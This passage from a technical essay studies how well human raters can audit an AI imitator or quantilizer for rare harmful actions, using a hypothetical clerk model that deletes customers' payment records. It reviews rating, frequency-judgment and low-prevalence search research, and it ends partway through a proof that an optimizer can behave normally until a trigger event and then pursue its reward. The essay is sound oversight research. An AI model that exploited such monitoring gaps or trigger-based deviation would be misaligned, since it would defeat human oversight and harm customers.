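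Social events may be harder to judge. Hu and colleagues compare their results with those of Kauf and colleagues (2023), who found that language models were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones when the difference depended on social knowledge. Hu and colleagues think that context can easily change how likely such events are. For example, a boy would not usually tutor his nanny, but he might if he is good at mathematics. The comparison concerns models, but human raters face the same difficulty when they judge a proposal without knowing the history of the case.

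Raters can also invent a context that makes a strange action seem reasonable. Hu and colleagues note that a reader might take "baking a cake inside a freezer" to mean preparing a dessert that sets in the cold, so they told participants to read everything literally. A rater in an audit might similarly assume that a deleted record was a duplicate. Assuming a good reason prevents false alarms on genuine actions whose reasons are hidden, but it also leads raters to accept actions that had no good reason.

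People disagree about unusual actions partly because the word "improbable" has no exact boundary and partly because their experience differs. A person who owns an air fryer may know that it can bake a cake, while someone who has never used one may think the idea absurd. Hu and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data do not separate them.

The distinction matters when an auditor combines several raters' answers. In Russell's experiment with articles, the majority vote of five expert readers was more reliable than most of the individual readers. But the majority may be wrong about a rare action because most raters have never come across it. If nine clerks reject the voucher for a peculiar sum and the tenth remembers sending one, a majority vote would discard the only correct answer. However, a rater who merely imagines a clerk sending the voucher would also say yes. The auditor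 can tell these two kinds of rater apart by asking whether they have done it or seen it done, and on what occasion.

Such a question could test for much smaller probabilities than a slider can. At 50 tickets a day and 200 days a year, twenty clerks with ten years' experience each have handled 2 million tickets in total. If clerks deleted payment records as often as the imitator does, once in 10,000 tickets, they would have done it about 200 times. If all twenty truthfully say they never have, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the real rate is below about 1.5 in a million. The imitator's probability would then be at least 67 times too high, which is enough to reject the imitator as a base for a quantilizer, and nobody would have to estimate a tiny probability.

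This depends on the clerks remembering and telling the truth. A clerk who had deleted records to hide a mistake would have a strong reason to deny it, so the answers would be least reliable for misconduct. Anonymous answers might help. Twenty clerks who have handled 2 million tickets between them also can't distinguish an action that happens once in 10 million tickets from one that happens once in 100 million, because they would usually have seen neither.

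## Typicality ratings compared with recorded frequencies

An auditor could have many people rate how typical an action is and convert the average rating into a frequency, instead of asking clerks what they remember. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) does something similar with sentences. Its method, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), combines people's typicality ratings with the probabilities that a language model assigns to the same sentences. A plausibility audit similarly needs to compare an estimate of the demonstrator's probability D(a) with the imitator's known probability M(a).

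### Why two numbers are enough

A sentence has countless features that might give away its source, but the best possible detector needs only two numbers. If people and the model supply items equally often, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person produced item a as

D(a) / (D(a) + M(a)).

This is below one half exactly when M(a) is larger than D(a), and only then does the ideal judge answer "machine". Word choice, length and tone affect the answer only by changing these two probabilities.

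The detector does not need the probabilities in their original units. Their logarithms would do, and so would a rating that always rises with the human probability. A less exact stand-in costs some accuracy, and Hashimoto and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let L be twice the error rate of the best detector that knows the true probabilities. Let I be the information, in bits, that the true probabilities would add about that detector's answer for someone who already has the stand-ins. Then twice the error rate of the best detector with the stand-ins is at most

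L + 2(1 − 2^−I).

If the stand-ins lose no information, I is zero and the two detectors do equally well. A loss of 0.1 bits can raise the figure by up to 0.13.

The HUSE score is twice a detector's error rate. With exact probabilities it would equal 1 − TV, so 0 means the detector can always tell the two sources apart and 1 means it can only guess.

### From ratings to a score

The model supplies its own probability for any sentence. Nobody can look up the human probability, so Hashimoto and colleagues used ratings in its place. For each writing task they proceeded as follows:

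1. They took 100 sentences by people and 100 by the model, written for the same contexts. In one task, for example, both wrote headlines for news stories.
2. Twenty online workers rated how typical each sentence was in its context, and the researchers averaged the ratings.
3. They took the logarithm of the model's probability for each sentence and divided it by the sentence's length, because a long sentence has a low probability merely from containing many words.
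4. They plotted each sentence as a point, with its rating on one axis and the model's figure on the other, and scaled the axes to have equal spread.
5. They guessed the source of each sentence from the 16 points nearest to it, and doubled the share of wrong guesses to get the score.

The rating form had six options, from "Very Typical" (something the rater expects to see all the time) down to "Rare" and "Invalid". The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another, and one printed average is 5.3, which is outside both ranges. This hardly affects the score because the classifier rescales the ratings. The form's wording is a bigger problem for an audit. Raters were told to consider whether a headline was grammatical, on topic and factually correct, so a low rating could mean either that people rarely write such a headline or that it failed one of these checks.

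Hashimoto and colleagues thought that up to 20 percent of the ratings were of poor quality, but that these errors were unrelated to the sentence and mostly averaged out. If raters err independently, the average of 20 ratings has an error about 4.5 times smaller than a single rating, but averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the raters share. Ten raters per sentence were enough when the model was easy to detect, while headlines needed more than 20.

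### How far the ratings track frequency

To check that typicality ratings can stand in for human probabilities, Hashimoto and colleagues compared the ratings with sentence counts from a large collection of Reddit comments. The correlation between the average rating and the logarithm of the count was 0.92. They chose Reddit because the raters knew it, and because its comments are short enough that some recur very often.

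The frequency scale in their plot spans six powers of ten, from one occurrence to a million. The clerk imitator's error on deletions spans four of them. If ratings fell evenly from 5 to 1 across those six powers of ten, an error that large would move the average rating by about 2.7 points, which 20 raters would be very unlikely to miss.

If the sentences were spread evenly over the six powers of ten, a correlation of 0.92 would mean that a frequency estimated from a rating was typically wrong by a factor of about five, and that about one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of more than 20. Such estimates are accurate enough to detect a 10,000-fold overestimate but not a twofold one.

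The more serious limit concerns the rarest sentences. Zero has no logarithm, so the plot includes only sentences that occurred at least once, and the test provides no evidence about sentences absent from the record. Even a single occurrence is a poor measurement, because it is compatible with an expected count anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. The researchers also removed profanity and comments with fewer than 10 upvotes from their Reddit data, which would have removed some of the stranger things people write. An auditor who extended the Reddit line down to 1 in 100 million would be assuming that people who can tell common remarks from uncommon ones can also tell rare actions from almost nonexistent ones.

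### Outputs that a model produces too often

HUSE's main result concerns a defect that ratings miss. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors likely words. At temperature 1, the model samples directly from its probabilities. At 0.7, it raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, so two words with chances of 80 and 20 percent get chances of about 88 and 12 percent.

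| Task | How the model produced text | Score from ratings alone | Score with model probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Direct sampling | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Headlines | Temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | Direct sampling | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | Temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Story endings | Direct sampling | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Story endings | Copying from the training data | 0.47 | 0.00 |
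| News sentences | Direct sampling | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines almost perfect, judging by ratings alone. A detector with only the ratings would have been right 54 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the model's probabilities were added.

When the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president and general manager, the model's headline reported this literally, while the journalist's was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Raters gave both headlines an average of 4.3. But the model assigned its own headline a log-probability of −0.9 per word and the journalist's −5.1, so it would almost never have written the journalist's. As with the simulated shoppers' purchases, the defect is in how often the model produces each kind of output, which raters can't judge from a single headline.

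Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with people who choose evenly among a set of sentences and a model that always produces the same one. A judge who knows the people but not the model can only check whether a sentence belongs to the set, and so does no better against this model than against a perfect imitation. But the judge can recognize a sentence outside the set without knowing anything about the model, because people are unlikely to produce it.

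This blind spot is less dangerous for a plausibility audit than it looks. M(a) cannot exceed one, so the ratio M(a)/D(a) cannot exceed 1/D(a). If clerks give a refund 60 percent of the time, an imitator can give refunds at most about 1.7 times as often as they do. Very large ratios are possible only for actions that people rarely take, and a rater has some chance of finding those actions odd.

Direct sampling also showed little of this defect. Adding the model's probability lowered the score by at most 0.09 in the four tasks, and Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that human evaluation suits systems that sample directly. This is mildly encouraging because an imitator's raw proposals are direct samples. However, the result is about typical sentences, since a sample of 100 will seldom include a rare one.

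The models date from 2018 or earlier, and published uses of HUSE with current language models are hard to find. Later researchers still assess the quality of single texts separately from the variety among many. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), raters judge how likely a single text is to be a Wikipedia biography, but see several texts together when judging how similar they are. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) accepts some language models as judges of single samples, provided researchers also measure diversity.

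Raters can notice a lack of variety if they see several outputs at once. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) collected four responses per prompt from each of two models and asked people which set was more diverse. The average answer favored the model trained for diversity on 17 of 18 prompts and was a tie on the remaining one. Four responses can reveal heavy repetition, but they will hardly ever show a rare action.

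### Why a high score certifies nothing

A detector with incomplete information makes at least as many mistakes, on average, as one that knows both probabilities. So apart from sampling error, HUSE can make a model look better than it is, but not worse. A low score is good evidence of a real difference even if the raters were careless, because the classifier still separated the two sources. A high score is as ambiguous as near-chance accuracy from human judges, because the ratings may not capture what is wrong with the model. In the temperature experiment, for example, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.26 when the detector had one more number to use.

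With 200 sentences, sampling error also gives the news model's score of 0.86 a margin of roughly 0.14 in either direction. The safety target worked out earlier for a quantilizer with q at 1 in 10 would require a score of at least 0.9999.

### How people judge the frequency of rare events

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested people on events as rare as the clerk's deletions. They took the yearly rates of 41 causes of death in the United States from official statistics. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, saw pairs of causes and judged which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how many times more likely.

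One pair of causes of death, botulism and emphysema, has almost the same probabilities as the clerk example. Botulism killed about 1 American in 100 million each year, and emphysema about 1 in 9,400. Most participants ranked them correctly (86 percent of the students and 94 percent of the League members). But the students' average estimate was that emphysema was 24 times as likely, and the League members' was 190 times, while the true figure was 10,600. For five other pairs with true ratios between about 8,000 and 13,500, the students' average estimates ranged from 164 to 5,600. People could usually tell which cause was more common, but their estimates of how much more common it was were very unreliable.

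In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of deaths directly. They gave one group the yearly total for motor vehicle accidents (50,000) as a reference point and another the total for electrocution (1,000). The table shows some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers).

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, group given 50,000 | Estimate, group given 1,000 |
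|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 2,696 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, caused more than half as many deaths as lightning. On the curves fitted to the estimates, when actual deaths rise from 1 to 10,000, estimated deaths rise only 17-fold in one group and 48-fold in the other. The group with the higher reference point gave higher estimates for most causes because of it.

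Yet the logarithms of the average estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.91 with those of the true frequencies, about as high as in the Reddit test. Lichtenstein and colleagues call these correlations deceptive. The causes of death differ so much in frequency that anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than botulism will produce a high correlation. A correlation also doesn't show whether people understate the differences between frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Carroll in which estimates of word frequencies correlated at 0.92 with the true values, but rose so slowly that a 10,000-fold difference would have been estimated as about 200-fold.

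Frequency judgments are not always compressed. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 111 other students to compare the frequencies of English words, the judged ratios grew in step with the true ones. They suggest this is because people encounter words far more often than deaths. Reddit comments are more like words in this respect, which may be why the ratings did so well. Clerks see thousands of refunds, so they might judge the frequency of refunds equally well. They probably have much less experience with deleted payment records, as students do with botulism, and might judge those less accurately.

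The participants also tended to make the same errors. After allowing for the general compression, the students' remaining errors correlated at 0.90 with those of the League members. Averaging over both groups would have left most of these errors in place, whether there were 20 raters or 2,000. Many of the overestimated causes were dramatic, such as tornadoes and floods, while the underestimated ones included diabetes and asthma. The local newspaper had a similar slant, reporting homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. Pachur (2024) subtitled *The perception of dramatic risks* "Biased media, but unbiased minds", which puts the fault in what people hear and not in how they think. In an office, continued talk about one notorious deletion could likewise lead raters to overestimate how common deletions are.

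### A rating beside the imitator's probability

HUSE learns from labeled examples how to separate human items from machine items, so it doesn't need to convert ratings into probabilities. This won't work for the deletion, because even if one turned up in the sample, its 16 nearest neighbors would almost certainly be other actions. The auditor has to compare D(a) and M(a) directly, which requires converting ratings into frequencies. One way to do this is to have the raters also rate actions that the company has counted, then fit a curve from rating to frequency.

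If the curve shows that raters choose the lowest option for anything clerks do less than once in 1,000 tickets, they will give the same rating to the deletion and to the odd voucher that real clerks send once in 10,000 tickets. The imitator gives both actions a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is accurate for the voucher but wrong by a factor of 10,000 for the deletion. Because the auditor has the same rating and probability for both actions, no rule that uses only those numbers can flag the deletion without also flagging the voucher.

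If the lowest rating covers every action rarer than some frequency f, the auditor can show that the imitator overestimates an action with that rating only when M(a) is greater than f.

| Lowest rating covers actions rarer than | Do the voucher and the deletion get the same rating? | Overestimate of the deletion that the auditor can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | No | More than 10 times |
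| 1 in 1 million | No | More than 100 times |
| 1 in 10 million | No | More than 1,000 times |

The quantilizer's q determines how low f has to be. An action that goes undetected because M(a) is below f can still have a probability of up to f/q after selection. If q and f are both 1 in 1,000, this limit is one, so the quantilizer might take an undetected action every time. If q stays the same and f is 1 in 1 million, no single undetected action could have a probability above 1 in 1,000, although several together could.

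Numerical estimates might capture lower frequencies than a form with six options. The two groups estimated the frequency of botulism at about 1 in 540,000 and 1 in 2.3 million, when the true figure was 1 in 100 million. If raters misjudged the deletion to the same degree, the imitator's 1 in 10,000 would still look 54 or 233 times too high. But if they underestimated an ordinary action as badly as these groups underestimated diabetes, an accurate imitator would look 18 or 38 times too high. A cutoff between the ratios for the ordinary action and the deletion would catch the deletion in either group, though only narrowly in the first. It would miss a tenfold overestimate of a rare action, because the raters' own overestimate would mask it.

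Warning raters about these distortions does not seem to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people earlier participants' wrong answers and asked them to improve on those answers. People who also received an explanation of the likely causes improved on 53.8 percent of the answers, while the others improved on 52.4 percent.

They mention two more promising ideas from other researchers. One is to mark the scale with familiar events of known frequency. The voucher could mark 1 in 10,000, but the company has no recorded action to mark 1 in 100 million. The other is to break a hard question into easier ones, which Armstrong and colleagues found could improve numerical estimates. Since a clerk handles about 100,000 tickets in ten years, the auditor could ask how many clerks in 1,000 would delete a customer's payment records in that time, and how often. At the real rate, one of the 1,000 clerks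 would do it once, while at the imitator's rate the average clerk would do it ten times.

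## Finding rare errors by inspection

A rater can reject a proposal to delete payment records only if it is among the proposals they read. They then have to notice it among thousands of refunds, and the auditor has to decide whether to believe the rater's flag. All three steps depend on prevalence, the share of faulty items among those the rater sees, which the auditor can change by choosing different items.

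### How many proposals to read

If a fault has prevalence p, the chance that n random items include at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. The clerk imitator proposes the deletion once in 10,000 tickets, so raters would have to read about 30,000 of its proposals, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. The quantilizer with q at 1 in 1,000 chooses the deletion about 10 percent of the time, so a rater would need to read only 29 of its choices, which would take half an hour.

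These numbers hold only if raters notice every deletion. If raters catch 90 percent, the requirements rise to about 33,300 proposals or 32 choices.

If raters find no faults in n proposals, they can be 95 percent confident that the imitator's true fault rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 proposals, that limit is 1 in 10,000. But the quantilizer can multiply the fault rate by 1,000, so faulty actions could still make up as much as 10 percent of its choices. To lower that figure to 1 in 1,000, raters would have to read 3 million proposals without finding a fault, which would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

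### What a flag is worth

Suppose raters flag 90 percent of faulty actions and 5 percent of sound ones. A million random proposals from the imitator contain about 100 deletions, and the raters flag 90 of them. They also flag about 50,000 of the other proposals, so only 0.2 percent of their flags are correct. A thousand of the quantilizer's choices also contain 100 deletions. The raters flag 90 of these and 45 of the 900 other actions, so 67 percent of their flags are correct.

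Schnell gives a similar example for essays. If a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of machine-written essays and 95 percent of human ones, 95 percent of its flags are correct when half of the essays are machine-written, but only 16 percent are correct when one in 100 is machine-written.

The next table repeats the calculation with the rates of Russell's novice and expert readers on GPT-4o's articles. Those readers were judging whether a person or an AI wrote each article, so their rates only illustrate what weak and strong judges might achieve in a plausibility audit.

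| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags at 1 in 10,000 | Correct flags at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rater | 90% | 5% | 0.18% | 67% |
| Novice readers | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.011% | 11% |
| Expert readers | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0.28% | 76% |

A novice's flag is very weak evidence of a fault at either prevalence. When 10 percent of actions are faulty, a flag raises the probability that an action is faulty to only 11 percent.

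At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, even the experts' flags would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. For half of the flags to be correct, a rater with a 90 percent hit rate could raise no more than about nine false alarms per 100,000 sound proposals. No experiment described so far was large enough to show that anyone can do this. Some of Russell's experts flagged none of the 30 human articles in a set, but 30 articles are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate that low.

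The auditor also can't work out the number of deletions from the number of flags. The hypothetical rater would flag 5.0085 percent of proposals if the imitator proposes deletions and 5 percent if it doesn't. Somebody has to investigate the flags, and a sample of 30,000 proposals would produce about 1,500 of them, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes each.

### How rarity affects judges

The table treats each judge's hit rate as fixed, but people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this with a simulated baggage screening task in which participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7 percent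 of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did.

Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. These figures alone don't show how many of the misses are due to rarity, because tumors and weapons can be hard to see even when they are common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, by a researcher who studied the effect of rarity in a hospital, suggests that it may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening.

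*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, which is 30 to 40 times the rate at which the clerk imitator proposes a deletion. Data from an airport-screening game are closer to the imitator's rate. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Some of the gap may be due to the rarest items being harder to recognize. Even so, the result is worrying for an audit, because an imitator may make many kinds of error that are each very rare.

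How precisely people know what they are looking for also matters, and judges looking for anything a clerk would not plausibly do have a very broad target. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 observers looked for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the broad-category targets were the rarer ones, observers missed 37.5 percent of them and only 5 percent of the specific objects.

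Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same happened when the researchers told participants in advance that blue dots would become rarer, told them to stay consistent, or offered the most consistent participants a $10 bonus.

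In their last study, which is closer to an audit, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. Other people had rated the proposals from ethical, such as listing cities one would like to visit, to unethical, such as licking frozen feces. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while students who saw a constant share did not.

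Raters who judge plausibility might respond in the same way. Once a company corrects the imitator's most obvious errors, raters may start flagging odd but genuine actions that they used to accept, such as the voucher for a peculiar sum. The company could then conclude that the imitator had not improved.

### Feedback and the direction of the error

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why rarity produces misses in some experiments and false alarms in others. They repeated the dot experiment online, with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was right. In an analysis of 51 participants, the same people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it when blue became rare. With feedback, they sometimes rejected even the bluest dots.

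Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "not blue" more often, suspect they have become too strict, and correct for it. They suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for the letter T among Ls. When targets became rarer, the 106 participants with feedback missed more of them, while the 98 without feedback made more false alarms and showed no reliable change in misses.

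Raters in a plausibility audit would usually get no feedback, since nobody knows the right answer at the time. This suggests that false alarms will be the main problem. However, if an auditor investigates the flags and tells the raters that 998 out of 1,000 were wrong, that feedback could teach them to stop flagging. Professional judges may also respond differently from volunteers. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Growns and Kukucka (2021) in which fingerprint examiners who received feedback missed more matches when matches were rare, while those without feedback did not change in either direction.

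### From visual search to reading proposals

A person searching an image can miss a target by never looking at it, which can't happen to a rater who reads a one-line entry such as "delete record 4471". Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked people's eyes while they searched for rare letters. Under ordinary conditions, participants missed 32 percent of the targets, and they never looked at the target in 17.8 percent of the trials that had one. More than half of the misses were therefore of a kind that raters can't make when auditing short entries, though they might make them when reading a long sequence of actions.

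Inattention can affect both tasks. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to people's attention drifting from the search, which could easily happen to someone reading hundreds of refunds a day. Rushed answers may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always give the same answer can get into the habit of giving it too quickly.

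In other respects the audit is harder, because a rater can read a proposed deletion carefully and still decide that a clerk might do it, whereas anyone who looks closely at a T can tell that it is not an L. The experiments on dots and research proposals are more like the audit, since people judged one item at a time and had to decide where a category ended, but their targets were still far more common than the deletion.

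For these reasons, the miss rates from visual search are only a rough guide, but they can be used to estimate how much the low-prevalence effect could matter. If it reduced the raters' hit rate from 90 to 60 percent, the auditor would need about 50,000 random proposals instead of 33,300, or 49 of the quantilizer's choices instead of 32. In either case the work increases by about half, which is small compared with the thousandfold difference between the two kinds of sample.

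### Remedies and their costs

The best-supported remedy is to plant known targets among the real items. Becker and colleagues gave participants 250 ordinary trials, 10 percent of which contained a target, and added 50 trials that all contained one, raising the prevalence to 25 percent. After each planted trial, participants learned where the target was. In two later experiments, planting raised the hit rate on ordinary trials from 68.0 to 75.6 percent and from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, with no significant change in false alarms.

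The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that Becker and colleagues planted. When participants searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were one letter, they became no better at finding the other. Planting deletions might therefore help raters notice deletions without helping them notice errors that auditors couldn't plant because nobody had thought of them, such as the imitator changing customers' addresses.

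Becker and colleagues also planted targets without giving feedback, and participants still found more of the kind that was planted often. They conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. This fits poorly with Cox's finding that, without feedback, prevalence did not affect misses. Cox compared prevalences of 20 and 80 percent, so the effect may appear only when targets are rarer, but neither study settles this.

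Airports already plant targets using the Threat Image Projection system, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners when they have found one. Many countries require the system, and screeners who do badly have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats, although current performance data are classified.

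Planting deletions also lets an auditor measure the hit rate, the share of deletions that raters catch. A random sample of 30,000 proposals contains about three deletions, too few to show whether raters catch 90 percent of them or 50. If the auditor plants 100 and raters flag 90, the hit rate is 90 percent with a margin of about 6 points, at least for deletions like the planted ones. Planting one deletion for every nine real proposals would also raise the prevalence of deletions to 10 percent. The auditor must exclude planted items when calculating how often the imitator errs.

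Most other remedies have done less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other colleagues had earlier tried seven, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets with feedback raised the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the added false alarms could outweigh the added detections. If the hypothetical rater's hit rate rose from 90 to 95 percent and their false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 percent.

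False feedback has a similar drawback. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues (2012) led people to believe they had missed more targets than they had. The participants then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Lyu and colleagues doubt that the method would keep working once people learned that the feedback was unreliable. Paying more for rare targets also helps, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

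Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not, and they warn that second readers are expensive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than double screening at improving sensitivity, the medical term for the hit rate.

Extra raters could help an audit mainly by removing false alarms. If three raters made independent errors and the auditor counted only unanimous flags, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 to 0.0125 percent and the hit rate from 90 to 73 percent. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 37 percent of flags would then be correct. But raters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an odd voucher that puzzles one clerk will probably puzzle the others. People can also miss the same target repeatedly. In one type of display tested in *Deterministic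 miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw the same display twice missed the target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced 6.8 percent.

One change to the instructions eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues report that Taylor and colleagues (not the group that proposed quantilizers) asked people to pick the item in each image that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. People picked the real target in most of the images that contained one. Airport screeners could not work this way, since they would have to pick something from every bag. The effect also returned when other researchers then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

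An auditor could use this method more easily, because nobody is waiting for the result. Raters could see proposals in batches of 100 and pick the least plausible one from each. A sample of 30,000 would produce 300 picks, which the auditor could check against company records instead of asking the raters for a second opinion. The method would find a deletion if it was the least plausible proposal in its batch. Nobody seems to have tested the method on actions.

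### Which items to inspect

The auditor can sample the imitator's proposals at random, choose only those with a low probability under the imitator, or take the actions that the quantilizer selects. The table assumes that 2 percent of proposals have a probability below 1 in 1,000, and that raters have a 90 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Items shown to raters | Share that are deletions | Items needed for a 95% chance of including one | Correct flags |
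|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 0.2% |
| Low-probability proposals | 1 in 200 | 598 | 8% |
| The quantilizer's choices | 1 in 10 | 29 | 67% |

Random proposals show how often the imitator produces each kind of action, regardless of what goal a later optimizer has. They are the best way to check refunds and requests for receipts, whose frequencies the auditor can compare with company records. For rare faults, they provide little more than the upper limit of 3/n on the fault rate.

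To find low-probability proposals, the auditor can have a program draw 30,000 proposals and discard the common ones, leaving about 600 for people to read. If raters find that 1 in 200 of these is a deletion, the auditor can multiply that rate by 2 percent, the share of proposals kept, to get the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. But some of the 600 would not be errors, because they would match unusual actions that real clerks take, so raters would probably raise more false alarms than usual. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, only about 2 percent of the flags would be correct.

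A cutoff can also exclude serious errors. Suppose clerks take an action once in a million tickets and the imitator proposes it once in 500. The imitator overestimates that action's probability 2,000-fold, but the program would discard the proposal as too common. The program also has to group proposals by what they do, because when the imitator writes in free text, nearly every exact wording has a tiny probability, even for an ordinary refund.

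Inspecting the quantilizer's choices takes the least work and directly shows how often the finished system would do something implausible. The auditor has to see these choices before the system carries them out. The result applies only to the score, value of q and kinds of ticket used in the test. An imitator that also tends to insult customers might pass while the score rewards closing tickets, then fail when the company starts to reward short conversations. Selection can also change how actions look, which may make the faulty ones harder to recognize.

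Inspecting 29 choices is enough to expose a fault that occurs 10 percent of the time, but if raters find no faults, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would have to inspect about 3,000 choices without finding a fault.

Raters who checked every choice before the system acted would face a harder task than the auditor, who needs only one confirmed deletion to reject the imitator. Raters with a 90 percent hit rate would stop about 90 of the 100 or so deletions among a day's 1,000 tickets, let about 10 through, and also hold up 45 sound actions. Customers would still lose their records 1,000 times as often as if the quantilizer drew from real clerks' actions.

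## What judges can catch when an optimizer selects the actions

Nobody seems to have run a formal plausibility audit on an optimizer's choices. The closest is an informal judgment in the 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Cohen and colleagues trained an optimizer that had to stay close to an imitator, saw it drift into strange behavior, and concluded that people would hardly ever behave that way.

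### Distance from the imitator and from people

Their optimizer was not a quantilizer. It learned from rewards, and instead of a cap on each action's probability it had a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. If P(a) is the probability with which the optimizer takes an action and M(a) is the imitator's probability, then

KL(P‖M) = the sum over all actions of P(a) × log(P(a)/M(a)).

The logarithm measures how strongly an action suggests that the optimizer, rather than the imitator, is acting. The sum is therefore the average evidence an observer would gain by watching the optimizer, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

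An optimizer that always takes an action with an imitator probability of 1 in 10,000 has a divergence from the imitator of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats lets the optimizer always take an action that the imitator takes as rarely as once in 22,026 times (e^10), and a limit of 20 nats allows one that the imitator takes once in 485 million. A quantilizer diverges from its base by at most log(1/q), which is 6.9 nats when q is 1 in 1,000.

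KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Training an imitator reduces KL(D‖M), the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator, and the budget limits KL(P‖M), the optimizer's divergence from the imitator. The designer wants KL(P‖D), the optimizer's divergence from people, to be small. Keeping the other two small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence, unlike distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a demonstrator who never takes some action, an imitator that takes it very rarely, and an optimizer that copies the imitator exactly. Here KL(D‖M) is tiny and KL(P‖M) is zero, but KL(P‖D) is infinite.

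In the hypothetical office, the clerks diverge from their imitator by only about 0.0001 nats. An optimizer that was certain to delete the payment records on a given ticket would diverge by 9.2 nats from the imitator and 18.4 from the clerks. A 10-nat budget for that ticket would therefore allow certain deletion if the company measured from the imitator, but not if it could measure from the clerks.

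### Why unfamiliar situations weaken the limit

Divergences add up over a series of decisions, so a limit on the total might seem to prevent an optimizer from misbehaving for long. Cohen and colleagues proved that it may not. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^−n, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the record. The proof has five steps:

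1. Choose an event that has never happened and is simple to describe, such as the arrival of ticket number one million.
2. Every program has a twin that behaves identically until that event, then pursues the optimizer's score almost perfectly.
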